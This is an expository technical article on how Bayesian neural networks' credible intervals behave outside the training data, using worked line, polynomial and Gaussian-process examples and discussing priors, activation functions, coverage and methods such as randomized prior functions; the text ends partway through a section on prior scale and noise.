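# Bayesian neural networks and their credible intervals outside the training data

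## What a credible interval claims and what it should do outside the data

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fitted values. Scientists and engineers use BNNs for regression, which means predicting a number such as a temperature or a stress from measured inputs, when they also want an error bar. The error bar is a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the probability, usually 95%, given the data. David MacKay and Radford Neal laid the foundations in the 1990s. The steps have stayed the same since, and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) lists them as specifying a prior over the weights, computing or sampling the posterior, and averaging the predictions.

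Within the range of the training data, an interval can usually be checked against nearby measurements. This is not possible under extrapolation, which means prediction at inputs beyond that range. People who use BNNs generally hope that the interval widens there by the right amount, but "the right amount" has more than one meaning, and an interval can satisfy one of them and fail another badly.

### From weights to a prediction

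A network is a function $f(x; w)$ that maps an input $x$ to an output using its weights $w$. Ordinary training searches for one setting of $w$ that fits the data. A network with thousands of weights usually has many settings that fit about equally well but produce different outputs away from the data. A BNN uses all of them, each in proportion to its plausibility.

Two ingredients determine that plausibility. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if a given $w$ were the true one; in regression it usually amounts to assuming that each observation equals $f(x; w)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation (sd) $\sigma$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two into the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data have been taken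 into account:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid f(x_i; w)).$$

A prediction at a new input $x_*$ then averages over every setting of the weights, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid f(x_*; w))\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can do this integral exactly for a network of useful size. In practice one draws $K$ sets of weights from the posterior, or from some approximation to it, runs $x_*$ through each of the $K$ networks and averages what comes out. The variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

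$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_*; w_k) - \bar f\,\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the $K$ outputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, which would remain even if the function were known. If three sampled networks give 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 at some input and the noise sd is 0.1, the epistemic variance is 0.087 and the aleatoric variance 0.01, so nearly all the doubt comes from the networks' disagreement. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the same split for noise that varies with the input, and point out that in many practical cases the boundary depends on the model: a richer model can turn some of what looked like noise into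 structure.

Whether the interval widens outside the training data depends on its epistemic part, which is large where the sampled networks disagree. For it to widen, the networks have to start disagreeing where there are no measurements to keep their predictions similar.

### A network with two weights

A straight line, $f(x) = a + bx$, is a network with two weights and no hidden layer, and its posterior needs no sampling. Take eleven measurements evenly spaced from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, a known noise sd of 0.1, and a flat prior, which gives every slope and every intercept equal weight. The posterior for the height of the line at $x$ is then normal, with sd

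$$s(x) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}} = 0.1\sqrt{\frac{1}{11} + \frac{x^2}{4.4}}.$$

Here $S_{xx}$ is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from their mean $\bar x$. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Introduction to Bayesian Regression* derives the formula for the case where $\sigma$ is also unknown, which replaces the normal distribution with a slightly wider Student $t$. The $1/11$ term represents uncertainty about the height of the line at $\bar x$. The other term represents uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with distance from $\bar x$ because a small error in slope moves the line more there. The interval therefore widens outside the data, with $s(x)$ rising from 0.030 at the centre to 0.056 at the edge of the data and 0.146 at $x=3$.

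This interval is for the underlying function. An interval for a new observation must also include the noise, so its sd is $\sqrt{s(x)^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.177 at $x=3$. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) makes the same distinction in frequentist terms, with a confidence interval for the function and a prediction interval for the observation. A physicist would use the interval for the function to estimate the law behind noisy readings, and the interval for an observation to compare a forecast with the next reading.

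The distinction matters for testing because real data contain observations and never the true function. In the line example, the epistemic part makes up only 8% of the variance of a new observation at the centre, but 68% at $x=3$. Checking the intervals on held-out points near the centre therefore mostly tests the noise level, and reveals little about the epistemic part, which accounts for most of the variance further out. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue more generally that one cannot tell whether a good score on the standard benchmarks comes from the epistemic or the aleatoric estimate, and that two wrong estimates can add up to roughly the right total.

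### Credible probability and coverage

The 95% in a 95% credible interval is a probability given one data set and one prior. In *VERaiPHY*, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) distinguish two readings of probability. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, which can apply to a fixed but unknown quantity such as the mass of a particle. A frequentist probability is a long-run frequency, which only the outcomes of repeatable experiments have. Coverage is the long-run frequency with which the interval contains the truth when we hold the true function fixed, redraw the noise and refit the model. Haußmann and colleagues stress that a 95% credible interval does not in general guarantee 95% coverage.

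A 95% credible interval must contain the true value with probability 95% if the true weights are a random draw from the prior and the data come from those weights with the assumed noise. By the definition of a posterior, this holds for each possible data set, and so also on average over data sets. It holds at every input, however far from the data. So if a correctly computed interval keeps missing the true value far from the data, the real function is of a kind that the prior gave little weight, or the noise model is wrong.

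Coverage is hard to measure on a single data set. Sluijterman and colleagues consider a line through the origin with a perfect 95% interval for its slope. On any one data set, the interval either contains the true slope or misses it, so the band around the fitted line contains the true line at every test input or at none of them. The measured coverage is therefore 1 or 0, and it averages 95% only over many repetitions of the whole experiment, which are possible in simulation but not with a single real data set.

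Averages over inputs can mislead as well. If a test set has 95 points within the training range, all covered, and five beyond it, all missed, its coverage is exactly 95%. Calibration should therefore be defined for a specified set of inputs. Intervals are calibrated on that set if their coverage equals the stated probability at every level, including 50% and 80% as well as 95%. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, distinguishes average calibration from two stricter requirements. Consistency requires calibration among predictions with the same stated uncertainty, and adaptivity requires it among predictions at similar inputs. Adaptivity is the relevant requirement for extrapolation, with similarity judged by distance from the training data.

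### When the truth is a sine

Now let the true function be $\sin x$ and the eleven measurements lie exactly on it, so that noise does not affect the fit. The fitted line has slope 0.886 and passes through the origin.

| $x$ | Line | $\sin x$ | Error | $s(x)$ | Error in sds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.841 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.100 | 8.6 |
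| 3 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 2.52 | 0.146 | 17 |

Within the data, the line stays within one standard deviation of the sine, and nothing there would suggest a problem. The sine leaves the 95% interval at about $x=1.2$, just past the last measurement. By $x=3$, the interval is 2.6 times as wide as at the edge of the data, but the error is 56 times as large.

The formula for $s(x)$ contains the positions of the measurements and their noise, but not the measured values. The interval at $x=3$ would therefore have had the same width if the truth had been a straight line, and its coverage would then have been 95%. Repeating each measurement a hundred times would not help either, because it would shrink the sd at $x=3$ to 0.015 but leave the error unchanged, at about 172 of the smaller sds. The epistemic variance here measures doubt about which line is right and has no term for the possibility that the function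 is not a line.

A neural network is far more flexible than a line, which is the usual argument for expecting it to do better. Sluijterman and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about which function in the model's class is best and uncertainty about whether the class contains the true function. They set the second aside on the grounds that networks can approximate nearly any function. This flexibility does avoid the line's particular error. But beyond $x=1$ a network can bend like a sine, carry straight on or turn upwards, and the eleven measurements are barely enough to distinguish these continuations. The interval's width at $x=3$ therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to each.

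### Gaps

A gap is a region without data between two groups of training data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a network should be uncertain in gaps as well as far from all data. They also argued that the usual benchmarks could not test this, because a test set picked at random from the full data has training points all around it. They made harder tests by sorting each data set by one input, removing the middle third and predicting it from the rest.

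Gaps and extrapolation are different problems, as the line shows. If we remove the five middle measurements, leaving three at each end, the interval for the function is narrowest at $x=0$, in the middle of the gap, where $s(x)$ is 0.041. This is right if the true function is a line, because data at both ends also constrain a line in between. Even if the true function is the sine, the error within the gap stays below one sd. The same wrong model is off by 17 sds at $x=3$, but it passes a gap test because data on both sides limit how far a smooth function can depart from the line. It could fail that test if the true function oscillated within the gap.

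When a model has many inputs, it is harder to tell which points are outside the training data. A point can lie within the observed range of every input and still be far from any training example. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that there is no universal mathematical definition of an unfamiliar input, so they treat an input as unfamiliar if it is improbable or impossible under the distribution that produced the training inputs.

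### What "widens appropriately" can mean

Calling a BNN's interval appropriate outside the data may mean that it follows correctly from the prior and the data. The interval around the straight line meets this standard because its posterior is exact, even though it misses at $x=3$. Correct inference also need not widen the interval away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model with just two candidate functions that differ everywhere. Once the data have singled out one of them, the correct posterior has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, however far from the data. An interval fails this standard when it is computed from an approximate posterior that gives a different width from the exact one.

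An engineer setting a safety margin instead needs the interval to cover the truth as often as stated at the inputs in question. No calculation from the training data alone can guarantee this, because it depends on how the real function behaves where nobody has measured it. The line meets this requirement if the true function is a line but fails completely if it is a sine. In a toy regression by Haußmann and colleagues, a BNN and three other methods all came close to nominal coverage inside the training range, but all departed from it once the test included points outside that range. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) points out that coverage must be judged alongside interval width, since anyone can raise coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide.

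The weakest claim is that the interval is wider where the errors are larger. This can be enough for deciding where to measure next, and Pernot accepts that flagging unreliable predictions takes less calibration than giving each one a trustworthy range. But it isn't evidence of coverage, because intervals can be ordered correctly and still be the wrong width. When Pernot doubled every uncertainty in a calibrated synthetic data set, their order stayed the same, but the variance of the ratio of error to stated uncertainty was 0.26 instead of the 1 that calibration requires.

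Credible intervals can also be too narrow even when a network's uncertainty is higher where its errors are larger. *B-ExposNet* (2026) describes a partly Bayesian network that estimates people's exposure to electromagnetic fields from drive-test measurements. Its uncertainty was higher in regions of larger error, but its 95% intervals contained only 79.17% of the test values, and no extrapolation was reported for the test set. *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) reports a clearer case of extrapolation. Its network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, predicted turbulent stresses for a flow geometry withheld from training. The epistemic uncertainty rose most where the new flow differed most from the training flows, but it was still too small to account for the error.

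## Choosing the network and prior that set the width far from the data

Outside the range of the eleven sine measurements, the spread of a BNN's predictions depends mainly on which networks the prior makes plausible. Few users choose that spread on purpose. It follows from the number of layers, the variance of the weights and the activation function (the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input), which users often choose because the combination trained well on an earlier problem. For a simple network, one can calculate by hand the prior width that these choices imply at $x=3$ or $x=300$.

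### The infinite-width limit

Start with one input $x$ and one hidden layer of $H$ units:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(u_j x + c_j).$$

Here $h$ is the activation function, $u_j$ and $c_j$ are the weight and bias going into unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight coming out of it, and $b$ is the output bias. Give them all independent normal priors with mean zero, with variance $\sigma_v^2/H$ for each $v_j$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for $b$. The sum then has $H$ independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as $H$ grows. The argument also works for the values of $f$ at several inputs taken together. In the limit the network is therefore a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance formula, or kernel, is

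$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(ux+c)\,h(ux'+c)\big].$$

Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996. D'Angelo and Henning recount that two groups extended the result to deeper networks in 2018. Without the division by $H$, the prior variance of the output would grow in proportion to the width of the layer.

The limit is useful because a GP has an exact posterior in regression with normal noise. Its variance at a new input $x_*$ is

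$$s^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*,$$

where $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the covariances between $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is the reduction that the data bring. As with the straight line, the formula contains the positions of the measurements but not the measured values. The width far away thus comes down to how large the prior variance is there, and how strongly the prior correlates the function's value there with its values at the training inputs. Both depend on $h$.

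The table gives the prior sd of an infinitely wide one-layer network with unit variances and no output bias. The radial-basis units are bumps of width 1, with centres drawn from a normal distribution of sd 3.

| Hidden unit | $x=0$ | $x=10$ | $x=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 0.71 | 7.1 | 71 |
| Cosine | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Radial basis | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Near the origin these networks look much alike. At $x=100$ they have nothing in common.

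### Tanh networks and their ceiling

The tanh function lies between $-1$ and $1$, which puts a ceiling on the prior variance of the output. If the last hidden layer has $H$ units with outputs $h_1,\dots,h_H$, and each last-layer weight has variance $\sigma_v^2$ (this time not divided by $H$), then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2 \sum_{j=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}[h_j^2] \le \sigma_b^2 + H\sigma_v^2.$$

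With 32 units and $\mathcal{N}(0,2^2)$ priors on the weights and the bias, the variance is at most $4\times 32+4=132$, so the standard deviation is below 11.5 at every input. This holds for any number of earlier layers because the argument uses only the bound on the last hidden layer's outputs.

The prior sd of 11.5 is in the units of the target, so rescaling the data is in effect part of choosing the prior. If the target has been rescaled to have sd 1, a prior sd of 11.5 is very large. If the target is a temperature left in kelvins, a reading of 300 lies 26 prior sds from zero.

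Strictly, the ceiling applies to the prior. The posterior interval also levels off, because the hidden units saturate far from the data in any direction and each sampled network flattens to a constant. Measurements near the edge of the data provide information about that constant, so the interval usually levels off well below the ceiling.

Priors can also be too wide. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, observe that people commonly put an independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior on every weight and bias, whatever the size of the network. They report that with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, which is orders of magnitude too large for normalised data.

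Such a number comes from the way variance grows through a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU halves the mean square of its input, so fifty of them feeding the next layer multiply the variance by 25, and the bias adds 1. Starting from 1 in the first hidden layer, the variance goes to 26, 651 and 16,276, and reaches 406,901 at the output, an sd of about 640. Dividing each weight's variance by the number of inputs to its layer, as Foong and colleagues do in their own experiments, reduces the output sd to 1.4.

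D'Angelo and Henning ran this comparison on a one-dimensional regression in 2021, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based sampling method that is exact in the limit of many draws. The networks with scaled and unscaled priors both fitted the data well, but their intervals away from the data were very different, and a user could not have told from the quality of the fit which to trust.

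### ReLU networks and growth with distance

A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear. Travel far enough from the data in a straight line and you pass the network's last kink, after which its output at distance $d$ is simply $\alpha+\beta d$. The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ differ from one sampled network to the next, so the variance across networks is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + 2d\,\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha,\beta) + d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta).$$

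The variance grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the interval widens in proportion to distance, as it did around the fitted line. Here, though, the slope is that of the network's outermost piece, on which there may be few measurements or none.

The infinitely wide version grows at the same rate. With unit variances and no output bias, its kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \frac{r\,r'}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

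where $r=\sqrt{1+x^2}$, $r'=\sqrt{1+x'^2}$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(1,x)$ and $(1,x')$. The distance between the two inputs appears nowhere in it. At $x=10$ and $x'=20$ the angle is tiny and the prior correlation is 0.999, so a measurement at 10 goes a long way towards determining the function at 20. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the real function is nearly straight out there.

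### Cosine and radial-basis units

A cosine unit never saturates and never takes off. It keeps oscillating with the same amplitude at any distance, and the oscillations of different units drift out of step. With unit variances and no output bias the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \tfrac12 e^{-(x-x')^2/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-(x+x')^2/2-2}.$$

The second term is small near the origin and vanishes elsewhere. The remainder depends only on the distance between the inputs and has the same form as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, a standard choice in GP regression. The length scale $\ell$ is the distance over which function values lose their correlation, and a larger prior variance on the input weights shortens it.

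Suppose a GP has an RBF kernel with prior sd 1 and length scale 1, and we make a single measurement with noise sd 0.1. The posterior sd is 0.80 at a distance of 1 from the measurement and 0.99 at a distance of 2, and by 3 it has returned to the prior value. A wide cosine network behaves the same way. If it has an output bias, however, the data reduce the uncertainty from the bias everywhere, because the bias is the same at every input.

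Radial-basis units can make the interval too narrow far from the data. Each unit is a bump, $e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma_g^2}$, with a random centre $\mu_j$, and the network's output varies only near the bumps. If the centres have a normal prior with sd $\sigma_\mu$, the prior variance at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-x^2/(2\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_g^2)}$. With $\sigma_\mu=3$ and $\sigma_g=1$, as in the table, the variance at $x=10$ is 0.5% of its value at the origin. An interval from this network would widen just outside the data and then, further out, narrow again to the uncertainty in the output bias. The width returns to a constant prior value only if the centres spread well beyond every input where a prediction will be made.

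Far from the data, the predictive variance should return to its prior value for functions that stay within a known range, and grow with distance for functions that trend. The RBF kernel does the former, which is often treated as the ideal. Its interval of about $\pm2$ contains the sine everywhere. If the true function is the line $f(x)=x$, however, the RBF interval at $x=10$ is still about $\pm2$ around zero and misses the true value of 10. A ReLU network could easily cover the line because its interval grows with distance.

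### Does the width follow the data?

The flexibility of neural networks does not guarantee that the networks that fit the data will differ enough elsewhere. This also depends on the prior, which must include a wide enough range of functions that agree on the data but differ away from it. D'Angelo and Henning set out to test whether the priors people use in practice meet this condition. Their model with only two candidate functions is the extreme case of a prior with too few functions to differ away from the data.

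They took 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane, centred on $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$, and mapped the epistemic sd over the surrounding area. They treated the problem as regression so that the infinitely wide networks would have exact posteriors. A GP with an RBF kernel had low uncertainty at the clusters and high uncertainty everywhere else, as one would hope. The infinitely wide cosine and radial-basis networks gave similar maps, except that the radial-basis network's uncertainty faded towards the edges. The two-layer ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the data closely.

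To check whether these results depended on infinite width, D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with HMC. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding GPs. Their shape came from the model itself, not from the errors that fast approximations to the posterior introduce. On a second data set of two concentric rings, a ReLU network again failed to show high uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings, whereas the RBF kernel and the radial-basis network did.

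Their explanation starts from the formula for $s^2(x_*)$. With an RBF kernel, the first term is a constant and the second is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, much like a standard estimate of the density of the inputs, so the epistemic variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the data. With a ReLU kernel, the first term is not constant and the second does not measure distance, so there is no reason to expect a large variance wherever data are scarce.

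I would not read this as a general recommendation of RBF-like networks, because the result depends on having few inputs. D'Angelo and Henning also fitted GPs to images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs and two digits coded as $-1$ and $1$. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty to test digits when its length scale was short, and low uncertainty to some unfamiliar images when it was long. No length scale in between avoided both errors, because some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some of the test digits were. The kernel of a one-layer ReLU network separated digits from pictures of clothing about as well as the RBF kernels, or slightly better.

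They also suggest finding the inputs at which the model is most certain and checking whether they look like training data, which requires no list of unfamiliar inputs. For the ReLU network on digits, these inputs barely resembled the training data.

### When a better prior narrows the interval

D'Angelo and Henning argue that a prior that improves prediction may reduce uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic prior cut the mean squared error on held-out points from 0.029 to 0.014 and made the observed data more probable. But its uncertainty did not rise outside the training range, because a model that has learned one cycle can predict the others by repeating it.

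They support the example with the PAC-Bayes bound from statistical learning theory, which limits the expected error on new data by a combination of the training error and the distance the posterior has moved from the prior. If the prior already concentrates on the right sort of function, the posterior needs to move less, so restricting the prior in this way tightens the bound. High uncertainty away from the data instead requires a prior with many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

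A periodic prior can give narrow intervals far from the data, which is a problem for someone who wants a warning whenever an input is unfamiliar. I think it is mostly not a problem for someone who wants coverage. If the function is periodic, a narrow interval at $x=100$ is correct, and the wide RBF interval ignores what the user knew. If the function is periodic only within the training range, the narrow interval will miss the true value and the model will give no warning. The prediction depends on an assumption that the data can support inside their range but cannot check outside it. Adding a physical law to a network relies on the same kind of assumption, but there are better reasons for it.

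### Widening without limit and still missing

A ReLU network's interval keeps widening with distance from the data, but it may never cover the truth. Work on classifiers shows why. A two-class network computes a number called the logit, which a sigmoid curve turns into the probability of one class. With a single fitted set of weights, a ReLU network's logit grows in proportion to distance in almost every direction, so its confidence approaches 100% even on inputs that look nothing like the training data.

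Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a normal distribution on the weights keeps the limit below 100%. They used a standard approximation: if the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the probability is about

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows like $d$ and $v$ like $d^2$, so the fraction approaches a constant. This holds even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution. The constant also depends on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a larger prior variance lowers the confidence far from the data, down to a minimum, but also lowers it near the training data.

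"Fixes" is a strong word for this result, since the constant that the confidence approaches can be close to 1. If the logit has mean $2d$ and variance $d^2$, the fraction tends to $2/\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx3.19$ as $d$ grows, and the confidence tends to 96%. The table compares this case with a single fitted network and with a variance of $d^3$.

| Distance $d$ | Fitted weights | Variance $d^2$ | Variance $d^3$ |
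|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 53% |

The $d^2$ column rises with distance, so this network's predictions become more confident farther from the training data, even though its epistemic variance grows without limit.

In regression, an output with the same mean $2d$ and sd $d$ has a 95% interval from about $0.04d$ to $3.96d$. If the truth is a sine, it never exceeds 1, so it lies below the interval from $d=25$ onwards. The network extrapolates a trend, and its uncertainty grows in proportion to that trend.

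The cure in Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, is to add more kinks. Imagine ReLU units spaced evenly from the origin outwards without end, each with a small random weight. At distance $d$ a path has passed the kinks at every position $c<d$, and each contributes variance proportional to $(d-c)^2$. The total is

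$$\int_0^d (d-c)^2\,dc = \frac{d^3}{3}.$$

The sum of these units is again a GP and can be added to a network that has already been trained. The GP has mean zero, so it does not change the predictions, and it adds almost no variance near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie. Further out, the cubic term dominates, and the network's confidence tends to 50% with two classes and to $1/C$ with $C$ classes.

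In regression, the cubic term would restore coverage in the example, but at $d=100$ the interval would be roughly $200\pm1960$, wide enough to contain the sine and almost any other function one could propose. The theorem also gives no guarantee just outside the data, where most extrapolation takes place and where the size of the added variance matters more than its rate of growth.

When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned that size on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the network tended to stay overconfident on unfamiliar data. For photographs of everyday objects, adding a set of artificial noise images to the tuning reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 29.6% to 24.2%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. It also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

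### Priors built to stay wide

Several methods directly specify how wide the predictions should be away from the data. Danijar Hafner and colleagues proposed noise contrastive priors in 2018. Their method adds noise to the training inputs and penalises the network unless its predictions at the shifted inputs are wide. The user chooses how far to shift the inputs and how wide the predictions should be.

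Randomized prior functions, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in the same year, use an ensemble of networks. Each member is the sum of a trainable network $f_k$ and a network $p_k$ with fixed random weights. At the training points, $f_k$ learns to output $y-p_k$, which cancels $p_k$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, the training loss doesn't require $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$, so the members keep some of their original spread.

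How much they keep depends on $p_k$, and the usual choice turns out to be poor. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that random ReLU networks of the kind commonly used for $p_k$ were almost straight lines across the range of a one-dimensional test problem. When $f_k$ cancels a nearly straight line at a few clusters of data, it also cancels most of it everywhere else, so the uncertainty between the clusters collapses. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced $p_k$ with a sum of random cosines, which approximates a GP with an RBF kernel, and the uncertainty between the clusters remained.

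They then ran gap tests like the 2019 ones on eight standard regression data sets, and measured how often a badly predicted point in the gap had a higher stated uncertainty than a point from the familiar region. The cosine prior scored 0.844 on average, the ReLU prior 0.749, and a plain ensemble without added priors 0.734, where chance would give 0.5.

The cosine prior was no better than the ReLU prior at indicating how large the errors were. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and error averaged 0.176 with the cosine prior and 0.177 with the ReLU prior, while the plain ensemble did better, at 0.304. In these experiments, the random functions and the networks that cancel them use only the inputs, not the measured values. The resulting width therefore depends on where the data were, which helps in recognising a gap, but not on how hard the function is to predict there.

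Using a fixed set of random cosines as the whole model, instead of adding them to a flexible network, is also risky. Such a model can be uncertain only about its finite number of output weights, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that it can systematically understate uncertainty away from the data. The infinite-width result that makes cosine units attractive is not a reliable guide to this finite model.

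*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) puts the prior on the process that generates the data instead of on the network's weights. To draw one network from the posterior, Vashishtha gives the real observations random weights, adds made-up observations drawn from a distribution the user chooses, and trains the network on both. Repeating this with new random weights and new made-up observations gives a set of networks. These networks agree where real data are plentiful, because the real observations outweigh the made-up ones, but where there are no real data each network follows its own made-up observations.

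The test problem was a ring of 300 measurements with no data in the hole. The invented inputs came from a uniform distribution over the whole square around the ring, and the invented targets from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. Vashishtha measured the networks' disagreement in nats, a unit of information, and found that it averaged 1.41 in the hole and 0.18 on the ring. The averages were 0.54 and 0.14 for an ensemble with randomized prior functions, and 0.29 and 0.06 for a plain ensemble. For a network with independent normal distributions on its weights, fitted by variational inference, uncertainty was slightly lower in the hole (0.07) than on the ring (0.09).

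The method clearly produces wide intervals in the hole, but the invented targets made that almost certain. If the predictions are roughly normal, 1.41 nats with the problem's noise sd of 0.3 corresponds to an epistemic sd of about 1.2, not far from the 1.5 used to generate the targets. The hole is also a gap within the data, so the result doesn't test extrapolation. There were no invented points beyond the edges of the square, and the width there would again depend on the activation function and the training.

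### Someone has to choose where and how much

All these methods need a person to specify where the interval should be wide and by how much. In 2021, D'Angelo and Henning pointed this out for methods that find a prior over weights that matches a chosen GP. They noted that one of these, the ridgelet prior, matches the GP only within a region that the user specifies in advance, and they compared specifying this region to training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The 2026 methods have the same requirement. Vashishtha states that the prior can give probability to a part of the input space only if the user's distribution of invented data reaches it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried four length scales for their cosines on each of five control tasks, and chose the smallest for three tasks and the largest for the other two.

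The objection is correct, but it also applies to an ordinary network. A wide ReLU network with unit variances has a prior sd of 71 at $x=100$, whether or not its user knows it. An engineer who has to write down a spread for invented temperatures can at least compare it with what a furnace can do, whereas hardly anyone could judge the variance of a third-layer weight that way. The difficulty is more serious with many inputs, because nobody can list all the places where a combination of readings might be new, and invented points scattered over a 50-dimensional space leave nearly all of it empty.

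The data also cannot determine how wide the interval should be. If Vashishtha had given the invented targets an sd of 3 instead of 1.5, the interval in the hole would have been roughly twice as wide, and no measurement on the ring could have shown which width was right.

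## Setting flexibility and noise, which trade fit inside the data against width outside it

We can fit a quadratic and a cubic to the same eleven sine measurements, again with flat priors on the coefficients and a noise sd of 0.1, and compare them with the line. Typical error here means the root mean square error at the eleven inputs.

| Model | Typical error inside | sd at $x=1$ | sd at $x=3$ | Error at $x=3$, in sds |
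|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 17 |
| Quadratic | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| Cubic | under 0.001 | 0.089 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The training range alone gives little reason to prefer any of the models. The best-fitting cubic makes the measurements only 1.6 times as probable as the line does. Even if the true function were a line, two extra coefficients would typically improve the fit by more than that by fitting noise. For a new observation at $x=1$, the sd, including noise, is 0.115 under the line and 0.134 under the cubic. At $x=3$, the sds are 0.18 and 4.0.

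The cubic coefficient causes most of this difference. Given the data, its standard deviation is 0.16. Near $x=1$, an error in it mostly cancels against an opposite error in the linear coefficient. At $x=3$, the cubic term is 27 times its size at $x=1$ and the linear term only three times, so the errors no longer cancel. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only for data like the training data, and that whether the stated uncertainty rises elsewhere depends on the method.

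The cubic's 95% interval at $x=3$ covers the truth, but it runs from $-9.1$ to 6.7, which is too wide to be useful for predicting a sine. Statisticians call the narrowness of a predictive distribution its sharpness. Sharpness is useful only together with coverage. The line's interval, for example, is very sharp but misses the truth.

The log predictive density, which is the logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the observed value, measures both at once. For an observation on the sine curve at $x=3$, it is $-100$ for the line, $-6.2$ for the quadratic and $-2.4$ for the cubic. The cubic therefore scores worse than a normal distribution with mean 0 and sd 1, which would score $-0.9$ and requires knowing only that the output stays small.

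### Prior scale, noise and network size

The user of a BNN chooses a network size, a prior scale, a noise sd and sometimes a temperature $T$, which multiplies the posterior variances in the cubic example. That example shows how the prior scale, the noise sd and $T$ can affect the fit and the intervals.

| Setting | Typical error inside | sd at $x=1$ | Prediction at $x=3$ | sd at $x=3$ | Error in sds |
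|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, noise sd 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.089 | $-1.2$ | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Prior sd 0.1 on each coefficient | 0.11 | 0.073 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Noise sd learned from the residuals | under 0.001 | 0.0004 | $-1.2$ | 0.02 | 71 |
| Temperature 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.009 | $-1.2$ | 0.40 | 3.4 |

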